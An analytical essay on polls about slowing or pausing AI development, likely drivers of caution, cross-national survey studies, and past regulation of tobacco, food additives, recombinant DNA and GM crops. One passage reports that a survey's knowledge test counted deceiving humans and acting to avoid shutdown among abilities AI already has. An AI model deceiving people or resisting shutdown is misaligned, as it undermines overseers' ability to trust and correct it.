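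Reports of this poll also differ over whether a majority wanted the pause. *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, reports that a majority of adults in the US, Canada and Europe wanted one. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), from the Greek outlet To Pontiki, correctly reports a plurality. Support passed 50% only in the UK, at 50.8%, and the margin of error was 2.2 points.

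A respondent may think AI is developing too fast and still not want the government to do anything about it, perhaps because she doubts the government would handle it well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

### Support for several plans at once

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the answers to its survey. It published the results in the same month that it launched the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. The institute's sponsorship can't explain the general support for slowing or pausing AI, because news organisations with no such campaign also found more people in favour than against. But the 30% and 34% figures come only from this survey, so how the pollsters obtained them matters more.

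Before giving their views, respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI mentioned systems that could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and said that many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI might take only months or even weeks. It also gave the other side, mentioning enormous possible benefits, and called the subject controversial. Of the respondents, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called human extinction a good reason not to. Most people, however, have not read such a text. The survey measured what people think after a short briefing, and because every respondent got the briefing, the results can't show how much it changed their views.

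In separate questions, respondents said whether they supported or opposed each of several approaches. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and about as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Regulating AI like software came third, ahead of the immediate pause (64%), even though software companies can usually release a product first and fix its faults later.

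These groups must overlap a good deal. If 73% supported slow development and 64% supported a pause, at least 37% supported both. By the same arithmetic, more than a quarter of respondents supported both the pause and software-style regulation.

A person can consistently support more than one approach. She may want a pause, expect not to get one, and approve of heavy regulation as the next best thing. She could even accept software-style rules as better than none. But some answers are hard to explain this way. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and a larger majority supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster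 proposes, which probably inflated support for every approach, including the pause.

For this reason, the questions that made people choose a single position are better evidence. On those questions, only 5% wanted developers to build either kind of AI as quickly as possible.

Bryson Gillette also reported that better-informed people were more cautious. Of those who scored high on a 16-question test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI never built or built only after it is proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. I would not give this finding much weight even if the test were neutral, and it is not quite neutral, because the abilities the test listed as ones AI already has included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down.

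People who already fear AI are more likely to believe it can do both, so they are more likely to score well. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI were more open to unrestricted development.

### Putting a price on caution

A country that holds AI back could miss out on medical advances, economic growth or a lead over its rivals, and pollsters get different answers depending on whether they mention these drawbacks.

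In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the US than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. But people who chose safety may not accept the US falling behind, since many presumably hope for both.

Public First asked people directly whether it was acceptable for their country to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. To Pontiki reported that in several of the six countries, more people found this acceptable than not. Caution therefore still had more support than opposition there when the question mentioned a drawback, though by pluralities rather than by three to one. Support for caution was weaker among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Nearly half of them said that the US should not fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, while 44% favored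 pausing and 40% favored continuing.

The AP-NORC poll asked people to rate each of the government's priorities separately. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Because respondents didn't have to choose between priorities, the ratings show which ones more people consider important, but not how much of one they would give up for another.

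Support for the pause itself was lower when people had to weigh it against AI's benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of Americans supported a pause. A year later, no more than 51% chose one in any of Politico's countries, including the US, even though the industry's warnings had grown louder. Public First's question made people choose between a pause and "significant benefits", and it didn't promise that the pause would end once AI was proven safe. The pause option also included the claim that AI is already good enough, which might have put off people who want a pause but find today's AI disappointing. Because the two questions differed in several ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

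Falling behind and losing "significant benefits" are still vague. The shoppers in the insecticide study had to say how many extra cents they would pay per bottle. A comparable question about AI might be whether people would accept a pause that delayed a cancer drug by two years, or by ten.

Not everyone who sees a risk of catastrophe wants a pause, either. In every country in Politico's poll, at least 55% saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity, but fewer than 55% wanted a pause. Those who see a risk but don't want a pause may think it would fail, or may mean something fairly mild by "moderate".

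The answer labels affect these results too. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI in an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. That is well below Politico's 55 to 65%, but Politico's range includes respondents who chose "moderate", about 26% on average. Without them, about 29 to 39% remain, which is close to the ABC figure.

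### The undecided

About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure whether a slowdown would be good or didn't answer. Only about 1% of AP-NORC's respondents didn't choose one of the three answers about pace. People who don't have a settled view will probably give one if the pollster makes it easy enough. That is a more likely explanation for the difference than Americans making up their minds in the week between the two polls.

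Another question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, compared with a similar one in the ABC poll, hints that undecided people lean in AI's favour. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while half were unsure or gave no answer. In the ABC poll three weeks later, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. If the two samples held similar views, the extra answers in the ABC poll added 31 points to "good" and 18 to "bad". People without a firm opinion would then be more favourable to AI than people with one, and pressing the third who were undecided about a slowdown might reveal more opposition than the 13% implies. This is a guess, though, because asking about AI's impact so far is not the same as asking whether it is good or bad.

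Many Europeans are also undecided about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In five European countries, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

Poll results also depend on who is surveyed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Later that month, AP-NORC found that 64% of all adults thought so. Age may explain part of the gap, since AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and young Americans are less likely to vote.

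There is much less evidence from outside North America and Western Europe. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A year earlier, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that more people were concerned than excited. The two surveys covered different sets of countries. They also measured different feelings, so someone who likes her chatbot but worries about future AI could count as positive in one and concerned in the other. Neither result shows whether people want AI to slow down. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and European surveys, warns against generalising from them to the rest of the world.

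### Has opinion moved since 2023?

In 2023 the pollster YouGov asked Americans about a pause on certain kinds of AI development. Depending on the framing, 58 to 61% supported it and 19 to 23% opposed it. That support was close to the 64% that the Future of Life Institute reported in 2025, and higher than the share that chose a pause over continued development in September 2026. The wording changed each time, so we can't tell from these polls whether support rose or fell, but a majority already supported a pause before the alarms of 2026.

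A better test is to repeat the same question, as Reuters and Ipsos have done since March 2026 with their question about AI's impact on society. The share of negative answers reached a high of 39% in September, up from 36% in August, but each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the increase can't be distinguished from chance.

Familiarity with the idea of pausing AI has probably changed more. In 2023 the idea was new to most people, and some respondents must have formed a view on the spot. By September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Their answers may now be firmer even where the percentages are much the same.

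### What would count as proof?

The polls are good evidence that more Americans want AI to slow down than want it to speed up or continue at its current pace, and that this holds across party lines, though more weakly among Republicans. They are much weaker evidence that Americans support any particular rule, and weakest as evidence that they want AI held back until it is proven safe. Bryson Gillette reported no question about what would count as proof that AI is safe, and the published accounts of the other polls mention none.

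"Proven safe" could mean that the system passed a fixed set of tests, that most scientists agree it is controllable, or that it could never cause a catastrophe. Passing the tests might take months, and ruling out any catastrophe might be impossible. Support for drug-style regulation suggests that many people would accept less than certainty, because regulators approve drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough. But respondents may have been thinking of the long drug trials rather than the side effects.

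People might also disagree about whose proof of safety to accept. Respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind. But one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and this was most common among those who opposed building advanced AI under present conditions. Some of these respondents might reject any safety case because nobody they trust could vouch for it.

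The regulator from the earlier example would face this problem even if her evidence improved. Suppose new tests persuaded both of her advisers that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 1,000. She could then meet her own 1% limit, but she would not know how many of the 34% who asked for proof would consider that proof.

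## Is it doubt, danger or distrust that shapes these views?

A poll can count the people who want AI development to slow down without showing why they do. Some dislike not knowing what AI will do, some expect it to do harm, and some distrust the companies and governments in charge of it. These groups would probably react differently to the same news about AI.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new system causes a disaster between 0 and 10%, and further research then shows that it is 5%. This should reassure someone who dislikes not knowing, for the same reason that people prefer to bet on an urn with a known mix of balls. It shouldn't matter much to someone who fears the disaster itself and had assumed about 5% all along. Someone who distrusts the company that built the system will want to know who paid for the research before believing the result.

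Now suppose an improved off switch cuts the chance of disaster from a known 5% to a known 1%. The person who fears the disaster should worry less, but nothing changes for a person who minded only not knowing the odds, because they were already known. Or suppose a new law gives independent inspectors control of the system and the odds stay the same. Only the person who distrusts the company then has a reason to change her mind.

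Most people's views probably reflect some mixture of doubt, danger and distrust. A government would want to know how much each one matters, because even extensive test results may do nothing to reassure people who don't believe the testers.

### Safety or innovation?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI whose features the researchers varied at random. A proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

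Random assignment gave the safety and innovation proposals the same mix of other features on average, so any difference in how often people picked them must be due to their purpose. People picked the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%. That 12-point gap was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features.

The gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were compared directly. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. For the average to be 56%, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal in about 61% of the remaining pairs. But the preference was mild. When respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, a safety purpose added only about 0.2 points, and even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint. Many people who would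 choose a safety law over an innovation law would apparently accept either.

The averages hide large differences between countries. The regime labels below come from V-Dem, a research project that classifies political systems.

| Country | Regime | Safety's lead over innovation, in points | Government's lead over firms, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Liberal democracy | 22 | 5 |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 21 | 6 |
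| US | Liberal democracy | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | Liberal democracy | 14 | −3 (may be chance) |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 9 | −3 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 3 (may be chance) | 2 (may be chance) |
| China | Closed autocracy | 1 (may be chance) | 10 |

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, but they showed little preference between regulation that served safety and regulation that served innovation, so wanting rules evidently doesn't imply wanting caution. The small leads for safety in China and India become statistically significant without the weights that match each sample to its population. In India, some respondents counted 17 times as much as the average respondent, which makes the weighted estimate very noisy. People in both countries probably have a slight preference for safety, but it is much weaker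 than in Britain or Germany.

Safety's lead was also nearly the same for AI in the workplace (12 points) as for AI in warfare (14 points), although the possible harms range from a lost job to a missile hitting the wrong house. If respondents had based their answers on a careful estimate of danger, the two leads might have differed more. Some respondents may just have liked the sound of "people's safety", even though Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with a short text on both benefits and risks.

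### Why "unpredictable" doesn't settle it

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how predictable AI's consequences for society were and whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk. Respondents preferred safety more strongly if they thought the consequences were unpredictable, saw AI as more of a risk, or expected it to affect them badly.

This is weaker evidence for doubt and danger as explanations than it first appears, because the researchers assigned only the proposals at random. They measured people's beliefs about AI, which may share a cause with their policy preferences or result from them. A translator who has lost half her clients to software may find AI unpredictable, expect harm from it and want strict rules, all because of the lost clients. Someone else may already favour strict rules and call AI unpredictable because it helps her case. Lundgren and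 Tallberg write that their findings point to a "mechanism" behind people's preferences, but this kind of comparison can't support that claim.

These beliefs also overlap. People who found AI unpredictable tended to see it as riskier (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one) and to trust technology companies less (−0.27). The link between seeing AI as risky and distrusting the companies was stronger (−0.37 between risk and trust). Because the published comparisons examine only one belief at a time, the stronger preference for safety among people who find AI unpredictable could come from fear of harm or from distrust instead.

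One correlation in the same data counts against doubt as an explanation. People who found AI unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation (−0.07), while people who saw it as a risk were slightly more likely to agree (0.11). Both correlations are tiny, and respondents may have understood "unpredictable" differently, some taking it to mean that nobody knows the odds and others that they should expect nasty surprises.

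The evidence on distrust is just as mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between confidence in technology companies and support for regulation, though we would expect one if distrust of these companies drove the demand for it. Trust was linked to who people wanted in charge. Government's lead was larger among people with more confidence in their government and smaller among those with more confidence in technology companies. The two kinds of trust also tend to go together (a correlation of 0.44), so people who distrust the companies often distrust the government that would regulate them, which may be why their distrust doesn't turn into support for regulation.

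### People who find uncertainty hard to bear

A person can think AI is unpredictable without being bothered by it. Psychologists separately measure how much uncertainty bothers someone, which they call intolerance of uncertainty, with questionnaire items such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future."

In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine in July 2023, along with four questions about fear of robots and AI. Scores on the "prospective" part, which covers worry about what is coming and the urge to prepare for it, correlated with fear of AI at 0.24. The correlation was 0.20 for the "inhibitory" part, which covers freezing when things are unclear. Each part accounts for only about 4 to 6% of the differences in fear between people.

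The direction of the link fits the idea that doubt itself frightens people, but someone who worries a lot about everything would score high on both questionnaires even if AI's uncertainty played no special role. The participants were also not a cross-section of any country. They passed an online form along to friends, their average age was 21, and about three-quarters were women. Kerbage and colleagues warn against inferring causation from the results.

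The researchers also didn't ask about policy. Someone who can't bear uncertainty might want AI stopped, or might want it tested as fast as possible to end the uncertainty. The two parts of the questionnaire might even be linked to different policy views, since one describes an urge to find out and the other an inability to act.

### Countries that avoid uncertainty

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored whole countries on something similar. His uncertainty avoidance index, which runs from roughly 0 to 100, is meant to capture how threatened members of a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Denmark scores 23 and Poland 93.

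Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, combined these scores with a survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. Respondents said which of several problems they worried AI could lead to, and whether ethical AI needs "public policy intervention" or the industry can handle the issues itself. The researchers looked for links from a country's score to its people's worries, and from those worries to their preference for public intervention or self-regulation.

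| Worry about AI | More common where uncertainty avoidance is higher? | Link with wanting public intervention | Link with leaving it to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to when there is a problem | Yes | Positive | Negative |
| Unclear who is responsible, for example after a self-driving car crash | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| Discrimination | No clear link | Positive | Negative |

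Wilczek and colleagues found no significant overall link between a country's dislike of uncertainty and support for more government regulation of AI. But people in countries that scored higher on dislike of uncertainty were more willing to leave the matter to industry. The worries that went with a high score, such as having nobody to complain to and nobody clearly responsible, have at least as much to do with distrust as with unknown odds.

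Even these links are based on limited evidence. The study has thousands of respondents but only ten countries, two for each of five types of media system. Because the analysis adjusts for media system type, its evidence on uncertainty avoidance comes from comparing the two countries within each type. Poland scores 19 points higher on uncertainty avoidance than the Czech Republic, and France 11 points higher than Italy, but Sweden is only 6 points above Denmark, Austria is 5 above Germany, and Ireland and the UK have the same score. A finding about uncertainty avoidance in Europe therefore depends heavily on how Poles differ from Czechs and the French from Italians, and they differ in many ways besides uncertainty avoidance.

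The survey answers also date from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, so few respondents can have had today's frontier AI in mind.

*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) used newer data on AI and covered more countries. Across 61 countries, those with higher uncertainty avoidance tended to score lower on an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services, with a correlation of −0.31. When the researchers added Hofstede's other five cultural scores, such as individualism and long-term orientation, the link weakened enough that it could be chance (p = 0.061). The index also covers data and infrastructure, so a low score may mean that a country is short of money or engineers. Because it measures governments' readiness, a country could score high even if its public is nervous about AI.

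Hofstede built his index from answers that employees of one company, IBM, gave decades ago. Komatsu and colleagues list this among the index's limits, along with its treatment of culture as fixed. The questions were about stress at work, company rules and how long people planned to stay in their jobs. Not wanting to change employers is different from disliking unknown odds. In a 2002 exchange with a critic, Brendan McSweeney, Hofstede also accepted that cultural dimensions don't exist as such. They are summaries that researchers construct, so it is odd to treat one as the cause of anyone's opinion about AI.

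### Democracies are warier

A country's political system may also shape these views. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared attitudes to AI in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, found it less trustworthy and trusted it less. Democracy scores alone accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance between countries.

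About two-thirds of that effect disappeared once Kiss and Rosa-García allowed for national income, age, education and how much people knew about AI. The rest was still statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but not for trust. The pattern also held when they used democracy scores from 2017, so it can't simply be the result of recent AI weakening democracies.

They suggest that people who live with opaque decisions from above get used to them, and then mind less when a machine decides. People under authoritarian governments may also hesitate to criticise a technology their rulers promote, in which case the survey would exaggerate their enthusiasm. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a think-tank commentary, describes a similar pattern in a 31-country poll from 2023 and offers an explanation closer to distrust. In rich democracies,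 people rely on formal institutions when they deal with strangers, so they may not trust a new technology until an institution regulates it.

The regime explanation fits the seven countries in the choice experiment well. Safety's lead was largest in the four liberal democracies, smaller in Brazil, smaller again in India and smallest in China. Uncertainty avoidance fits less well, since preferences for safety were almost identical in Germany and the UK, which score 65 and 35 on Hofstede's index. Wealth could also explain the pattern, because the three countries with the largest leads are also the three richest. With only seven countries, several explanations can fit, and Lundgren and Tallberg point to an appetite for technology-driven growth in China and India.

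Country averages can also mislead about individuals. In the poll that Howell describes, people with more education and income generally trusted AI more than others in their country did, but countries with more education and income trusted it less. For the same reason, even a strong correlation between Hofstede's scores and national opinion wouldn't show that the individuals who dislike uncertainty are the ones who want AI held back.

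### The public, elites and experts

Lundgren and Tallberg found that the 23% of respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else did, and agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. This suggests that being ill-informed is not the main reason people want caution. But the questions were easy. One asked which of four companies is known for AI, and listed Anthropic alongside a shipping line, a mining company and an insurer. Answering that correctly doesn't show that a respondent knows how likely a catastrophe is.

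Social position seemed to matter more. Lundgren and Tallberg defined an elite of 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, and compared them with 6,446 who had none of these. Safety's lead was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and government's lead over firms was 8.6 points larger. Perhaps the elite expect to gain more from AI, or feel better able to cope if it goes wrong.

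Some of the apparent gap between social classes may be a gap between countries, because the comparison pools all seven. The survey classed 48% of its Indian respondents and 35% of its Chinese ones as having high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the UK and the US, so Indians and Chinese are probably overrepresented in the elite. Respondents from those two countries also had the weakest preference for safety, and the Chinese had by far the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparison exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance.

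These elites are mostly neither AI experts nor officials. Among the AI researchers Field surveyed, those who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried, so expertise doesn't always reassure people. The urn bets at the Paris climate conference are weak evidence that officials may dislike uncertainty slightly less than the public does, though an official who approves a dangerous system also risks her career.

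### An experiment that could tell them apart

None of these studies varied how well people knew the odds. An experiment could do that by describing the same AI system to everyone and changing only what they read about the risk. The harm should be specific, such as a failure that cuts power to a million homes for a week. One randomly chosen group would read that the chance is 5%, based on long experience with similar systems. Another would read that the chance is somewhere between 0 and 10% and that nobody knows where. Everyone would then say whether to release the system, hold it back for testing or forbid it.

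If both groups take 5% as their best guess, the expected harm for both is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 homes, so a difference in their answers would come from not knowing the odds. To measure how much that matters, further groups could read about systems with known chances of 1%, 3%, 8% and 10%. If people accept the uncertain system about as readily as one with a known 8% chance, doubt puts them off as much as three extra percentage points of danger. If they treat it like a known 5%, doubt makes no difference. Someone who judges by the worst case would treat it like a known 10%.

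The experimenters could test distrust in the same way, by varying whether the company or an independent inspectorate controls the system while keeping the source of the risk figures the same. They could vary the source separately. Running these experiments with the public, officials and AI researchers would show whether the groups differ in how much they mind doubt or only in how much danger they see.

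It is hard to ensure that every group expects the same amount of harm. Someone who reads "between 0 and 10%" may assume that the truth is close to 10%, and her caution would then reflect danger rather than doubt. The experimenters can't fix this by telling her that every figure in the range is equally likely, because that would give her the odds they meant to withhold. They would have to ask participants for their best guesses and check that these match across groups. They should also avoid describing the range as a disagreement between experts, since some readers would conclude that one side is incompetent or paid by the company, and their responses would then reflect distrust.

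Fox and Tversky found that people mind unknown odds more when they can compare them with known ones, so the experiment would also need two versions. In one, people would read only about the uncertain system, and in the other they would also read about the system with the known 5% chance.

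## What happened when earlier technologies were in doubt?

Governments have had to decide about uncertain technologies before, and in several cases we now know who was right. They put the burden of proof on different people for tobacco, food additives, recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, and these choices had different drawbacks.

### Tobacco

Lung cancer became six times as common among men over 45 between 1930 and 1945. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British doctors' response to smoking, describes how hard the cause was to find at first. Some people thought doctors had simply become better at diagnosing the disease. In 1947 the pathologist Ernest Kennaway published a study of death records that pointed to cigarettes, but it had little influence because few people then accepted statistics as a way to show cause.

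Stronger studies of smoking appeared in 1950. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* quotes the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, who in 1957 called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer. The US government published its formal report in 1964.

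Throughout this period, companies could sell cigarettes without first showing that they were safe. Critics had to prove the danger, so the companies only had to keep the question open. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee on the advice of John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because research could amplify the sceptics. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 industry memo.

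Funding research to delay action is hard to criticise, because people who want an answer fund research too. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* accuses universities, foundations and health organisations of becoming addicted to money for endless research in place of action. One way to tell the two kinds of sponsor apart is to ask them in advance what result would change their minds. The tobacco companies would have failed this test, because they kept disputing the harm in public after their own research had confirmed it.

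The first federal rule, in 1966, required each cigarette packet to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues note that tobacco companies lobbied for this weak wording and fought a bill in South Dakota that would have added a skull and crossbones. The companies also favoured voluntary agreements. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document from a large British-based firm as evidence that the industry knew these agreements didn't work and used them to prevent binding rules.

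When smokers later sued, the tobacco companies changed their argument. The historian Robert Proctor told a symposium in 2007 that the companies now claimed everyone had always known smoking was bad, so a person who started in 1962 had only herself to blame. This is hard to reconcile with the decades they spent telling smokers that scientists had proved nothing.

The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Delay didn't cause all of these deaths, since many people would have smoked despite warnings on the packet. *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States* (Holford and colleagues, 2014) gives a better guide to the harm caused by delay. It estimated that measures against smoking had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the US between 1964 and 2012. An earlier start would probably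 have saved many more people, though nobody can say exactly how many.

The documents prove deceit by one industry, but not that everyone who asks for more evidence does so to create doubt. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw on this history for AI policy, say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives.

### The Delaney Clause

Congress took nearly the opposite approach to food. Under the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, a manufacturer had to show that a new additive was safe before selling it. For most harms, the standard was a reasonable certainty of no harm, but the rule for cancer was absolute. A clause named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York, barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that appropriate tests had found to cause cancer in people or animals, however little of it people ate and however useful it was.

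This was a reasonable response to ignorance. In 1958 nobody knew whether a carcinogen could have a safe dose, or how to work one out. Chemists also couldn't find very small traces, so in practice "none" meant none that a laboratory could detect.

Suppose a carcinogenic chemical leaks from packaging into food at 0.1 parts per million. A laboratory that can detect one part per million finds nothing, and the food is legal. Twenty years later, another laboratory can detect one part per billion. The same trace is now 100 times the detection limit, and the packaging may no longer be allowed, although nothing about it has changed. Better instruments have made the standard a thousand times stricter without a vote in Congress. Meanwhile, toxicologists were testing many more chemicals, often at the highest doses animals could tolerate, so the list of known carcinogens also grew.

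In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of saccharin, and the FDA proposed a ban, though it admitted that the dose was more than a person would get from 800 diet sodas a day. Dieters and diabetics protested, because saccharin was the only sugar-free sweetener left on the American market. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Researchers later traced the tumours to a process in rats' urine that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

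The FDA also tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating that one carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 9 million and the other at most 1 in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had used the second dye throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled against the agency because a matching clause for colour additives allowed no exceptions.

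With pesticides, the clause may even have increased the danger. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council report, pointed out that the clause could block a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones approved before modern tests existed. This is the same trade as in zero-risk bias. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and returned to the standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm.

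The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a food dye that causes tumours in male rats, while saying that the way the dye causes these tumours does not occur in people.

Regulators treated the nitrites in cured meat more flexibly. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that scientists in the 1970s found that nitrites can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. The US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount and required processors to add a compound, such as vitamin C, that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of these carcinogens.

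The history of tobacco supports the case for an absolute rule. A company can spend decades disputing how large a risk is, but that dispute is useless if the rule applies however small the risk. The drawback is that regulators must also act on risks far too small to be worth the trouble. We know roughly what saccharin users stood to lose, but not which useful additives companies never developed because a rat got a tumour in early testing.

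### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg didn't know, and he postponed the experiment.

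In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, though most other biology could continue. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference* matched safeguards to how dangerous each experiment seemed. The least worrying experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. More worrying ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists put off a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most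 dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these safeguards into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

The burden of proof was now on the experimenters, but they could meet it by containing an experiment as well as its estimated danger required, without proving it harmless. Because work could continue within those limits, it produced the evidence needed to revise them. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it survived poorly in their guts. In a high-security laboratory in Maryland, government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again in the following years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

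Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. One could therefore call the episode a false alarm. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

The delay did hamper some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin had to take its work to a military laboratory in England that was secure enough. A rival team working with the company Genentech made insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which was exempt from the strictest rules. But patients got human insulin in 1982, so the pause probably didn't hold medicine back for long.

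The episode is weaker evidence for self-regulation than people sometimes suggest. The scientists mostly agreed about what could go wrong, and they depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. Even so, one university laboratory in San Francisco used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. The organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was so worried that it halted some of Harvard's work until residents had reviewed it. Since the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether these safeguards would have worked against a serious one.

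### Genetically modified crops

Recombinant DNA became a commercial issue when companies put genetically engineered crops in fields and supermarkets. The doubts were whether the new proteins would cause allergies and whether the crops would harm insects or pass their genes to wild plants.

In 1986, US officials decided to regulate genetically modified products under existing laws, based on a product's characteristics rather than how it was made. The FDA announced in 1992 that it would generally treat food from modified plants like other food unless something in it was new or raised a safety question. Developers consulted the agency before selling, but the law didn't require them to. In the European Community, a 1990 directive required developers to get permission before releasing anything made by genetic modification.

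So the same maize could be an ordinary crop in Iowa and a suspect one in France. Modified soya from the US also reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people who ate beef. The soya arrived later that year. Many Europeans had just learned not to trust officials who told them food was safe, and another study of soya would not have restored their trust.

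In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops, and the EU approved none from late 1998 until 2004. The US, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The WTO did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

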